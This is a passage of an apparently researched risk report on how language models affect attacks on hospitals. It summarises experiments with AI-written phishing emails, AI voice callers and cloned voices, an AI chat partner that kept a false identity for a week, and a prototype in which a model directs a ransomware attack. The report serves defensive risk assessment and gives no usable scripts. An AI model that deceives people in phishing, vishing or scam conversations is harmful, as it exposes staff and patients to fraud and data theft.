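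In a similar earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and colleagues sent 112 people emails written by GPT-4, emails written by humans according to a set of persuasion rules, emails that combined the two, and ordinary phishing emails from online collections. GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, according to the summary by Czybik and colleagues, and the human-written ones reached up to 79%. About a year later, AI-written and human-written emails both had a click rate of 54%. The AI emails probably did improve, as Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the newer ones needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. But the click rate for human-written emails also fell by 25 percentage points, which accounts for more than half of the narrowing. The two experiments had different participants and different human-written emails, and neither was large enough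 to measure a trend.

### Two student theses

Two theses add evidence from real inboxes, but their comparisons are weaker. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, from Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign in a professional services firm. The AI-personalised emails got more clicks than generic emails from the firm's earlier campaigns. The rate at which people went on to do what the email asked, which most experiments don't measure, also rose. Part of the rise could be due to changes in the subject, the season or the staff between campaigns.

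It also found that emails tailored to the organisation persuaded more people to complete the action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because too much personal detail looks suspicious. The customised email in Rome also used a fact about the hospital and none about the recipient. If organisational detail is enough, attackers need to know which courses, suppliers or software a hospital uses, but they don't need public profiles of its clerks and nurses, many of whom probably have none.

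Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, tested a system that received only an email address and did the rest by itself. Students at the Polytechnic University of Milan clicked on its personalised emails much more often than on one generic email. Getting the recipient's name right was essential, and a subject close to the recipient's interests increased clicks the most. But the students who got personalised emails had filled in a form during courses on cybersecurity and machine learning, while the university's IT department supplied the recipients of the generic email. People who have filled in a form may expect to hear more, and students of cybersecurity may be warier than others, so this difference could bias the comparison in either direction.

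### What people say they would do

Some researchers ask people for their opinions instead of sending them deceptive emails. This lets the researchers test details that would be unethical to use in a real inbox, such as the names of colleagues.

In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the US for facts about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails with four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open its link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

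| Information in the email | Would open the link | Convincingness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Name and job title added | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Responsibilities added | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Colleague and project added | 43.0% | 64.3 |

Going from the least to the most detail raised the share of people who said they would open the link by a factor of 1.35. This is a smaller effect than in either click experiment, but the survey measured something different. All its emails were AI-written and already mentioned the right employer, so even the least detailed ones were more convincing than ordinary spam. People who know an email is phishing are also judging how well it would work, and some may say they would click in order to praise it.

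Participants' comments show why more detail does not always help. They mentioned personal details in 61% of their explanations of why an email was convincing, but also in 31% of their explanations of why one was not. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because the job did not involve any. Others distrusted an email because colleagues would normally have called or used a chat program. A model that guesses wrongly about how a hospital works will make similar mistakes.

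Francia and colleagues also found signs that people are less likely to report more convincing emails to a security team. Among people who would not have opened the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Across all responses, reports fell from about 25% to 16%.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) showed 70 people either AI-written phishing emails or real phishing emails from an industry database, along with harmless business emails. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, people rated the real phishing emails 4.44 and the AI-written ones 2.75, slightly lower than the harmless emails at 3.11.

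The gap is large, but the comparison is biased in AI's favour. The real phishing emails came from a database of messages that someone had recognised and reported, so the most convincing ones are likely to be missing. The participants saw screenshots without links, and the emails had been written for other people, so nobody could notice that a personal detail was wrong. Suspicion ratings also can't be converted into click rates. The same study cites older work in which information from a person's social network raised the success rate of phishing 4.5-fold, from 16% to 72%, so personal information can have a large effect even without a language model.

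### Newer models and hospital staff

The strongest model in any of these click experiments dates from 2024. No published experiment seems to have sent real people phishing emails written by a model released in 2026, and AI companies' safety reports on their new models do not seem to include one either. The measured multipliers therefore come from models about two years older than those attackers can use.

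Writing quality no longer seems to limit how well AI-written emails work. The Utrecht thesis found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini, and Heiding and colleagues would have left most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails unchanged. Research on the recipient is a more likely limit. The Braunschweig models read at most five web pages about each person and made poor use of long profiles. A current model can search for much longer, check whether it has found the right person and look for something the person is dealing with that week. It would probably match the human writer in Braunschweig, who had only seven minutes for each email. It might do better, but no experiment has measured by how much.

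There also seems to be no published trial of AI-written phishing on hospital staff. The only health care study among the 56 that Chen and colleagues reviewed is about detecting phishing. About a quarter of Heiding's university volunteers worked or studied in the life sciences and health care, but they were not employees on a ward.

Hospital staff differ from university staff in ways that could move the multiplier up or down:

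- Academics publish their names, projects and travel, and even so, 48% of the Braunschweig employees had no public information that the researchers could find. The share is probably higher among nurses, porters and billing clerks, so personalising emails to them would be harder. An attacker can choose the employees who do have profiles, but those may not have the most useful accounts.
- Hospital staff already click on generic emails more often than the staff in Braunschweig did. A multiplier of 4 is impossible for a lure like the San Diego template that fooled 31%.
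- A fact about the hospital, like the training course in the Rome test, can be worth more than a fact about the person. A model would have to find such a fact from outside, and none of the experiments tested whether it can.

### A range for the success multiplier

The multiplier depends on what the attacker would have sent without a language model. The values below are judgements based on the click experiments and apply to one email that has reached one recipient's inbox.

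| Without AI, the attacker sends | With AI, the attacker sends | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic email | A generic email | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| A generic email | A personalised email | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| An email personalised by a skilled person | A personalised email | 0.4 | 1 | 1.7 |

The low and high values in the first row come from the interval for the two generic emails in Braunschweig. The middle value is also consistent with Bethany's finding that AI-written emails could match human ones.

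The second row has the widest range and matters most for an attacker who has been relying on templates. Its low value is the bottom of the Braunschweig interval for people with public profiles. The high value applies if a current model equals a skilled human writer, whose emails got 4.1 times as many clicks as generic ones in Braunschweig and 4.7 times as many in Heiding's experiment. The middle value of 2.5 is closer to the small models' 1.8 than to the human writer's 4.1 because the best current models have not been tested on real recipients, and because many hospital employees have little public information. Its closeness to the published 2.4 and 2.74 is a coincidence, since those figures overstate what the small models did, while 2.5 allows for how much models have improved since.

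For an attacker who already writes good personalised emails, the measured values run from 0.4 in Braunschweig to 1.0 in Heiding's experiment, whose interval extends to 1.7. The middle value is 1 because the stronger model matched the human experts and newer models are better still. Values below 1 matter only if the attacker accepts worse emails to send many more of them, since someone targeting one particular administrator can keep writing by hand.

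These multipliers apply to the chance that one recipient clicks. The chance that at least one person clicks rises by a smaller factor in larger mailings, especially where people already click often. With ten recipients, the middle multiplier of 2.5 makes at least one click 1.7 times as likely if a generic email fools 6% of people, as in Braunschweig, but only 1.3 times as likely if it fools 13%, the San Diego average.

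## Conversations and phone calls

An email gives an attacker one attempt to persuade its recipient. If she notices something odd and deletes the email, he never learns what the problem was. On the phone or in an exchange of messages, he can learn of her doubts and answer them. He can also spend days winning her trust before asking for anything, or keep her talking so that she has no time to check with a colleague. Phone calls also bypass email filters.

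A hospital's IT help desk is an especially useful target for a phone attacker because its staff can reset a password and register a new phone for login codes. An attacker who persuades them to do both can log in despite ordinary multi-factor authentication, because the codes now go to the attacker's phone.

In simulated attacks, calls and text messages fool more people than emails do. Verizon found that the median click rate was 40% higher by voice and text than by email (14% instead of 10%, for example). The finding comes from only 35 voice and text campaigns and doesn't separate calls from texts.

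Conversations still start only a minority of real breaches. Pretexting began 6% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, compared with 16% for phishing, though Verizon says pretexting has become more common at the start of ransomware and extortion attacks. The 6% covers all industries and includes pretexting by email and text. IBM's yearly study of breached organisations reports higher figures, with voice or text phishing in 17% of attacks and impersonation of people such as help-desk staff in 13%, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM uses different categories and studied 602 organisations, while Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches.

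### Calls to hospitals

HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes the typical help-desk call. The caller claimed to be a finance employee, knew enough personal details to pass the identity check, and persuaded the help desk to register a new phone. The caller then redirected payments to their own bank accounts. None of these cases involved ransomware, but HC3 noted that callers used similar methods against a hospitality and entertainment company in September 2023, and that attack ended in ransomware.

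Two months after the alert, the FBI and the health department issued a joint advisory about a similar campaign. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share warnings about cyberattacks, relayed the advisory in its bulletin *Social Engineering Tactics Targeting Healthcare and Public Health Entities and Providers* (2024), which drew attention to help desks.

In the 2026 campaigns, callers often phoned employees, posed as the IT department and sent them to a fake login page. Jones reported in September 2026 that social engineering had hit more than a dozen Health-ISAC members in a couple of months. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracks the web addresses that these gangs set up to imitate their targets. According to IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026), the addresses imitated finance firms about twice as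 often as health care organisations in August, but health care overtook finance in September. An imitation address shows that a gang planned an attack, but the attack may not have succeeded.

Many of the known victims are not hospitals. SC Media's *Health-ISAC warns of ShinyHunters’ increasing attacks on healthcare SSO accounts* (2026) names Medtronic, a medical device maker; DentaQuest, a dental insurer; iRhythm, a heart-monitoring company; and One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics.

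These gangs copy patient records and other files from cloud services and threaten to publish them, but they don't lock any systems. The thefts harm patients' privacy but leave ward computers working, so the 2026 campaigns have probably added little to the number of hospital shutdowns. However, a ransomware gang could use the same logins, and a caller who obtains one could sell it.

A successful call may also gain the attacker little. On 22 August 2026, a caller posing as a named member of the security staff phoned several employees of ReliaQuest, a security company. One employee entered a password on a fake page and approved the login on their phone. According to Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026), the intruder could see a menu of the company's applications but could not open any, because ReliaQuest allowed access only from devices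 it managed.

### Who was calling

ShinyHunters, an extortion gang, made many of the 2026 calls, and several other groups from the same loose criminal network, the Com, made others. Unit 42 found that one new group, which it calls Vortex, concentrates on health care and drug companies.

Nobody has shown that AI made any of these calls. HC3 mentioned voice imitation only as something attackers might try. According to Paubox's *Health-ISAC warns social engineering attacks targeting healthcare help desks*, the health department said it was unknown whether the help-desk callers in the cases it reviewed had used AI. Neither Health-ISAC's August alert nor IntelFusions' account of the later campaigns mentions AI callers.

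There is some evidence that the callers were people. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reported that an alliance including ShinyHunters was offering women $500 to $1,000 per call to phone IT help desks, and giving them a script. A gang with a reliable AI caller would have little reason to pay that much.

### AI callers in experiments

The most careful comparison of AI and human callers comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that phoned people who had fallen behind on their loans. In a random sample of cases, AI callers handled half for the first five days and people handled the other half. By the fifth day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Borrowers were also 21 percentage points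 less likely to promise payment to an AI on the first call they answered. The AI dates from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so the result mainly shows how much worse than people AI callers were then.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested a caller that used GPT-4 Turbo. They paid 240 people, recruited online, to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls. In one of them, the caller tried to get one piece of confidential information, either the chief executive's phone number or the secretary's login or social security number. The participants did not know the callers were AI.

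The researchers divided 240 volunteers into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the last. Overall, 124 volunteers (52%) gave the item away. The login column below is derived from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

| What the researchers told the volunteers | Gave away the item | Gave away the login, when the caller asked for that |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) | 14 of 20 |
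| Also: don't share confidential information with unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | 8 of 20 |
| Also: examples of such information, including passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) | 7 of 20 |
| Also: callers have deceived this company before, and you must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) | 6 of 20 |

Warnings worked much better here than training did in the San Diego hospital trial, but these volunteers had watched the warning shortly before the call. Of the 116 who did not give the item away, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. HC3 similarly recommends calling the employee back on the number the hospital already has.

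The trial showed that AI could do the job, but it had no human callers for comparison. In a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, an AI caller and a team of two experienced people each had 22 minutes to phone unsuspecting employees of real companies and extract details such as how the company protected its computers. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, who helped to build the AI caller, reports that it achieved 17 objectives and the human team 12. The humans still won by 1,500 points to 1,450, because their cover story got them the most valuable objectives early in the call.

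One 44-minute contest is limited evidence, and Carpenter was writing for KnowBe4, which sells training against such calls. *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks* (McKay, 2024) confirms that the humans won narrowly. The rules also banned asking for passwords, which a hospital attacker would want. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* describes another DEF CON contest, in which teams built AI callers to make live calls, but these competed against one another rather than against human callers.

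No published trial seems to have compared a 2026 AI caller with human callers on people who were not expecting a test. Current voice models struggle with ordinary calls. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested commercial voice agents on simulated customer-service calls. The best agent completed 44.7% of them and the worst 17.3%. The completion rate was 56% when the customer made two requests and 24% when the customer made four. Some agents mistook a television in the background for the caller.

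These tests may understate what a criminal could do with the same models. A customer-service agent has to make the right change to the right account every time, while a criminal can hang up on a call that goes badly and try someone else.

### Cloned voices

AI can also copy a particular person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that clones sound realistic but do not yet sound more human than real voices, whereas some AI-generated faces do look more human than real ones.

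Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used the openings of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. They played 22 listeners 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half in AI voices and half read by people from the same scripts. Listeners judged 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, but they also took five of the eight human clips for AI. The hesitations were written into the scripts, which may have made the human readers sound artificial.

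Other studies have found that listeners do better, with many putting accuracy at 60 to 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). But in experiments like that of Bhatti and colleagues, listeners know that some of the voices are fake and only have to judge them. A help-desk worker trying to solve a caller's problem would probably notice less.

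Voice cloning may matter less to hospitals than these results suggest. Help desk staff who serve thousands of employees rarely know a caller's voice, and most nurses don't know everyone in IT. The callers of 2024 and 2026 apparently succeeded without copying anyone's voice. A cloned voice would help most against someone who knows the impersonated person well, such as a clerk who gets a call that seems to come from her own director.

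### Winning trust over several days

Pretexting can also take place over days of messages. Someone posing as a new contact at a supplier might write to a billing clerk for a week before asking her to open anything. The closest experiment is on romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online and then persuade them to make fake investments.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers exchange messages with two partners for seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI system that relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more (p = 0.007)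 and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

The finding on trust is stronger than the finding on app installs. Only 22 people took part, and the difference between the ten who installed the AI's app and the four who installed the human's would be statistically significant on an exact test only if all four had also installed the AI's. The apps also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle game.

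The comparison probably also makes the AI look better than it should, because the human partners were university staff, not practised fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues expect that real scammers would do better. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not test whether AI is better at getting a first reply. A billing clerk can ignore a stranger. The experiment does suggest that a model can keep up a false identity for a week without serious mistakes. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, an ordinary excuse was enough to cover the mistake.

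### From volunteers to a help desk

None of these experiments took place at a hospital help desk, and the differences point in both directions.

The volunteers playing a secretary had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password, and some may have thought they were supposed to be helpful. A hospital worker can lose their job for resetting a password for the wrong person, and usually has an identity check to follow. These differences suggest that hospital staff would give attackers access less often.

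On the other hand, resetting logins is part of the help desk's job, while a secretary is never expected to read out her password. Nearly everyone who calls a help desk about a lost phone has lost one. If the caller says he is a doctor who can't open a patient's record, refusing him could harm the patient. The attackers described in the HC3 alert also had real personal details to give, which the AI caller in the 2024 trial did not need.

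The 30% rate at which strongly warned volunteers gave away a login is therefore not an estimate of how often a hospital help desk would give in. The DEF CON targets were more realistic because they were employees at work, but the rules on passwords kept callers from making the request that matters here.

### Whether AI matters more on the phone

There is a good argument that AI could change phone attacks more than email attacks. Criminals could already email a competent template to thousands of people for almost nothing, but each call takes up a person who speaks the language well, thinks quickly and is willing to commit a crime while talking to the victim. The offer of up to $1,000 a call suggests such people are hard to find. AI callers could remove that limit. JC Carruthers, one of the two human contestants at DEF CON, warned that scammers would no longer need a call centre full of staff,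 and call centres are what investigators now manage to find and close.

Few confirmed AI-run calls have led to a break-in anywhere, and none of the hospital cases above is known to have involved one. This is the main counterargument, but it is weaker than it seems because people who can't tell an AI voice from a human one won't report that the caller was an AI. It is more informative that the gangs were still hiring people to make calls in February 2026.

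Romance scammers also use AI cautiously. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using AI daily in their work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. The gangs also left the final step, getting the money, to their most skilled people.

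A lack of skilled callers may not be what limits ransomware gangs, either. Verizon puts the median ransom payment at about $140,000, enough to pay for roughly 140 calls at $1,000 each. Some defences also work equally well however persuasive the caller is, as long as the hospital sticks to them. SC Media reports that Health-ISAC advises never resetting a login during the call that requests it, and HC3 notes that some hospitals make employees come to the help desk in person.

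The experiments don't support a precise multiplier for calls. A current AI caller probably succeeds between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as a skilled human caller, with equal success as the central estimate. This is a judgement based mainly on the near tie at DEF CON. It also allows for the failures of voice agents in 2026 and for how people came to trust an AI over a week of messages. Any large increase in risk would therefore have to come from a greater number of calls rather than a higher success rate per call.

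Even a large increase in calls would have a limited effect while few attacks begin this way. If pretexting starts 6% of attacks and AI triples the number that succeed, the total would rise by 12% (0.06 × 2). If email deception starts 40% of attacks, a 30% rise in successful email attacks would add as much. Some of the extra phone attacks would steal data without shutting down the hospital's systems.

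## What AI changes in cost and number of attacks

Language models could also lead to more attacks by making each attempt cheaper. Even if AI-written messages are no more convincing than human ones, a criminal who can prepare them for almost nothing may approach more hospitals. The volume multiplier is the number of serious attempts on hospitals with language models divided by the number without them. Bulk phishing does not count as a serious attempt, so even a hundredfold rise in phishing emails need not change the multiplier.

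### What a personalised email costs

In the Braunschweig experiment, Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 personalised emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics card, or 45 seconds each. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated the computing cost at about $100, for a total of about $0.03 per email. A researcher writing by hand needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails. The 45 seconds are machine time, so an attacker can generate emails faster by renting more machines.

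Heiding and colleagues paid about $0.04 per email for stronger commercial models to research the recipient and write the message. Doing the same work by hand for four people took them 34 minutes per person. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues estimate that the writing alone costs $0.002 to $0.004 per email once the facts about the recipient have been collected.

How much this saves an attacker depends on what a person's time costs. Heiding and colleagues calculated with two hourly wages, and the table applies both to each experiment.

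| Cost of one personalised email | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 7 minutes | 34 minutes |
| By hand at $2.25 an hour (global average) | $0.26 | $1.28 |
| By hand at $34.55 an hour (US average) | $4.03 | $19.58 |
| With AI | $0.03 | $0.04 |

A hundredfold saving is realistic for a gang that would otherwise pay a fluent writer American wages. For a gang with cheap labour, the saving in Braunschweig would have been about ninefold. The handwritten emails there also got more than twice as many clicks as the AI-written ones, so at the global wage each click cost about $1.10 by hand and $0.29 with AI, less than a fourfold difference.

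These figures exclude the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimated that theirs took 260 hours, or $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wage. Spread over 4,010 emails, that would be $4.02 each, almost exactly the cost of writing them by hand at American wages. An attacker saves a large amount only by reusing the system on many more people. Current models write software much better than those of 2024, so building such a system probably costs far less now.

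### The claim of fifty times more profit

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. They calculated a phisher's profit per hour of work from these inputs:

- the chance that a recipient clicks, from their own experiment (about 54% for both the AI and the human experts);
- the chance that a click turns into money, which they set at 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%;
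- a payoff of $136 per success, an industry average across many kinds of phishing;
- 30 minutes of work for each expert email and one minute for each AI email.

The three rates come from legitimate online marketing because nobody had published a credible figure for how often a phishing click earns the attacker money.

With the highest rate and the global average wage, a human expert makes $9.40 an hour and someone using AI makes $341.90, or 36 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from speed, since the AI user sends 60 emails an hour instead of two and earns only slightly more per email (about $5.70 instead of $4.70). Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so their profit estimates are probably too high. That omission may not matter much for a $136 fraud, but in a ransomware attack most of the work comes after the click.

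The result also depends on the volunteers' high click rate. Including the cost of building the system, Heiding and colleagues estimate that an attacker breaks even after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. With the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4%, the same formula gives about 16,000 targets at the highest conversion rate and 66,000 at the middle one. At the lowest, the attacker loses money on every email. The 50-fold figure is evidence about mass email fraud, and an estimate for hospital extortion would need different numbers.

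### Which hospitals become worth attacking

An attacker who wants money has reason to attack a hospital when

chance of success × expected gain > cost per attempt

An attacker's expected gain depends heavily on the hospital's size. In Sophos's 2026 survey, the median ransom demand across all industries was $2.28 million for organisations with revenue of $1.1 billion to $5 billion, and about $140,000 for those with revenue below $50 million. A large teaching hospital could be in the higher band and a small rural hospital in the lower one.

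Most attacks earn the attackers nothing. Sophos's 2025 health care survey found that attackers locked the data in 34% of cases, 36% of providers paid, and payments came to 85% of the demand. Multiplying these figures gives an expected ransom per attack of about 10% of the demand.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt consists of 50 personalised emails and has a 1% chance of giving the gang enough access to launch ransomware.

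| | Large hospital | Small rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Median demand | $2,280,000 | $140,000 |
| Expected ransom per attack | $237,000 | $14,600 |
| Expected gain per attempt | $2,370 | $146 |
| Cost of 50 emails by hand, at American wages | $200 | $200 |
| Cost after a hundredfold fall | $2 | $2 |

Attacking the large hospital was already profitable, and cheaper emails add less than 10% to the profit from each attempt. An attempt on the small hospital loses the attacker $54 when a person writes the emails and earns $144 when a model writes them. At $200 an attempt, the attacker breaks even at a ransom demand of about $190,000. Organisations with revenue between $50 million and $250 million faced a median demand of $214,000, so the new targets would mostly be hospitals with revenue below $50 million.

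Even that group may not be new. Writing 50 emails by hand costs about $13 at the global average wage, and the small hospital was already worth attacking at that price. Sending a stock template instead costs about 50 cents, and the expected gain is still $58 if the template works 2.5 times less often than a personalised email, the middle estimate from the click experiments. The cost of writing emails therefore doesn't explain why attackers in the Minnesota database hit few rural hospitals and favoured richer ones. The most likely reason is the cost of the steps that follow the email.

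### The rest of the bill

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) estimated the cost of a ransomware attack at $4,200: $400 to buy access, $800 for the program that installs the ransomware and $3,000 for other costs. Free access would have lowered the total by less than 10%. The estimate is old, and prices on criminal markets vary a lot, but it suggests that an attacker could save little on the email alone.

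Some costs of phishing don't fall when emails get cheaper to write. Senders have to keep replacing their domains because filters block them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about a cent per email, more than Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues report for writing one. Criminals could already rent fake login pages and buy stolen logins from access brokers.

Defenders' costs are falling as well. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs between $3.36 and $8.94. At that rate, a hospital that receives a million emails a year would pay about $3,400 to $8,900 to screen them, while health care organisations in the Sophos survey spent an average of $1.02 million recovering from an attack. Wide use of such screening would make it harder for attackers to get their emails delivered, even if the emails cost very little to write.

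Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or rare skill needed for stages that used to require a lot of them. To find those stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the one on Ireland's health service, without AI. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for a colleague of average skill.

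| Stage | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software or other means of attack) | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or locking data) | 18% |
| Exploitation (making use of a weakness to get in) | 10% |
| Delivery | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised machines | 6% |
| Installation | 3% |

AI-personalised phishing saves money mainly on reconnaissance and delivery. If both became free, an attack would cost about 27% less, and the same budget would pay for 1.4 times as many attacks. Ransomware gangs can buy or rent much of their software, so weaponisation probably takes a smaller share of their budget. If the calculation leaves out weaponisation costs entirely, the same budget would pay for 1.7 times as many attacks.

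Both figures are rough. Rodriguez and colleagues chose exceptionally harmful attacks, several of them by governments, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Some of what they count as reconnaissance is studying networks and software, which cheap phishing emails don't replace. They also count some of the work of writing convincing emails as weaponisation, which shifts the estimate in the opposite direction.

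### The work after the break-in

Besides the technical work inside a hospital's network, a gang has to negotiate the ransom and launder the money. Negotiation alone can be substantial work. In the 2026 Sophos survey, 51% of the organisations that paid a ransom paid less than the original demand. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses is automating dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable cash.

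If a crew can handle only a few victims at a time, it will choose the ones that pay best. On the figures above, it would have to attack 16 small hospitals to earn as much as it would from one large one. As long as it can get into enough large organisations, it gains little from a cheap way into a small hospital. Health care has also become a less profitable target. The median demand on health care organisations fell from $4 million to $343,000 in a single year, according to Sophos, and ITPro's *Ransomware victims are getting better at haggling with hackers* reports that the sector's median payment of $150,000 was the lowest of any sector. When the expected gain falls by that much, many attacks stop being worth a skilled crew's time, even if writing the emails costs nothing.

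This limit could disappear if AI took over the later work too. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) argues that automation removes the shortage of skilled labour and makes small victims profitable. It describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model directs an attack from beginning to end, for about $0.70 a run in model fees. That figure excludes failed attempts, negotiation and laundering, and the prototype did not face a hospital's security team. But in the 2026 test, two models each completed a 32-step attack on an undefended simulated network, which suggests that the technical part of the argument is now plausible.

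Cheap automation of this kind would matter more to hospitals than cheap emails, because more break-ins would lead to shutdowns. Small hospitals would probably fare worst. In the 2026 Sophos survey, organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before the attackers locked or stole anything, while those with more than 3,000 stopped 46%. The share of all attacks that ended with locked data rose from 50% to 56% in a year, after two years of decline. The survey can't show whether AI contributed to the rise.

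### Beginners and foreign languages

Language models might also increase the number of attacks by enabling people who lack the skills or the English to attempt them. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in nearly 98,000 discussions of AI on cybercrime forums, from the release of ChatGPT to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. People who could already program saved time with AI, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts, which they already had before AI.

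In fraud, however, Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made a real difference in running fake accounts and writing approach emails, which could help beginners who phish for logins to sell. The study is limited as evidence about hospitals because it covers open forums, not organised ransomware gangs, and people with a profitable method have little reason to describe it in public. Most of the discussions also date from before 2026, so they are weak evidence of what beginners can do with current models.

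There is less evidence on the effect of better language. Romance scammers use AI to translate their messages, but the hospital test in Rome suggests that clumsy language did not stop phishers before AI. Fluency probably matters more on the phone, where a caller can't copy a template.

### A range for the volume multiplier

Murray and colleagues modelled a similar quantity, volume uplift, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Volume uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data theft by slightly more skilled attackers. In their ransomware scenarios, the number of attackers rose for small firms and hardly at all for large ones, as the formula for a worthwhile target predicts. Attempts per attacker were never the biggest reason for an increase in risk, partly because attackers risked attracting the police and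 were short of infrastructure.

Most of these estimates came from language models playing the role of experts. Human experts assessed only one of the scenarios, ransomware against small firms, and they expected a much larger rise in total risk than the models did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The scenarios are therefore more useful for showing which kinds of attack might grow than by how much.

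| | Volume multiplier | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Gangs already have access to more victims than they can handle, so cheaper emails change nothing |
| Middle | 1.3 | Gangs spend most of what they save on research and delivery on further attacks |
| High | 3 | AI also halves the cost of every other stage, and gangs use the whole saving for further attacks |

The middle value is slightly below the 1.4 calculated from Google's cost shares because some reconnaissance has nothing to do with phishing and criminals may keep part of the saving as profit. The high value is based on the same shares. If reconnaissance and delivery were free and everything else were half price, the same budget would pay for 2.8 times as many attacks. The high value also allows for AI phone calls, which could save much more than AI emails because human callers are so expensive.

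Cheaper emails may also lead an attacker to email more people at each hospital. That raises the chance that somebody clicks but not the number of attempts, so it belongs in the second term of the chain, not in this multiplier.

Only the time and cost per email were measured. The ransom figures come from a survey of victims, and the cost shares are estimates by ten experts. In all three rows, whether cheaper attacks lead to more attacks is a judgement. The answer depends mostly on how many victims a ransomware crew can work on at once and how many stolen hospital logins go unsold, and nobody seems to have published either number.

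## What real attacks show about the use of AI

Experiments measure how much language models could help attackers. Records of real attacks can show whether criminals use the models and at which step, but they rarely show how the same attack would have gone without a model. No single company or victim sees the whole attack, either. AI companies can read what a criminal asked a model to do, but often can't see how the criminal used the answer. Email companies see the message but not who or what wrote it, and victims know only what happened on their own systems.

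### Accounts that AI companies closed

The most detailed records come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches it to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Verizon used a slightly smaller set of 793 accounts for its 2026 report on data breaches.

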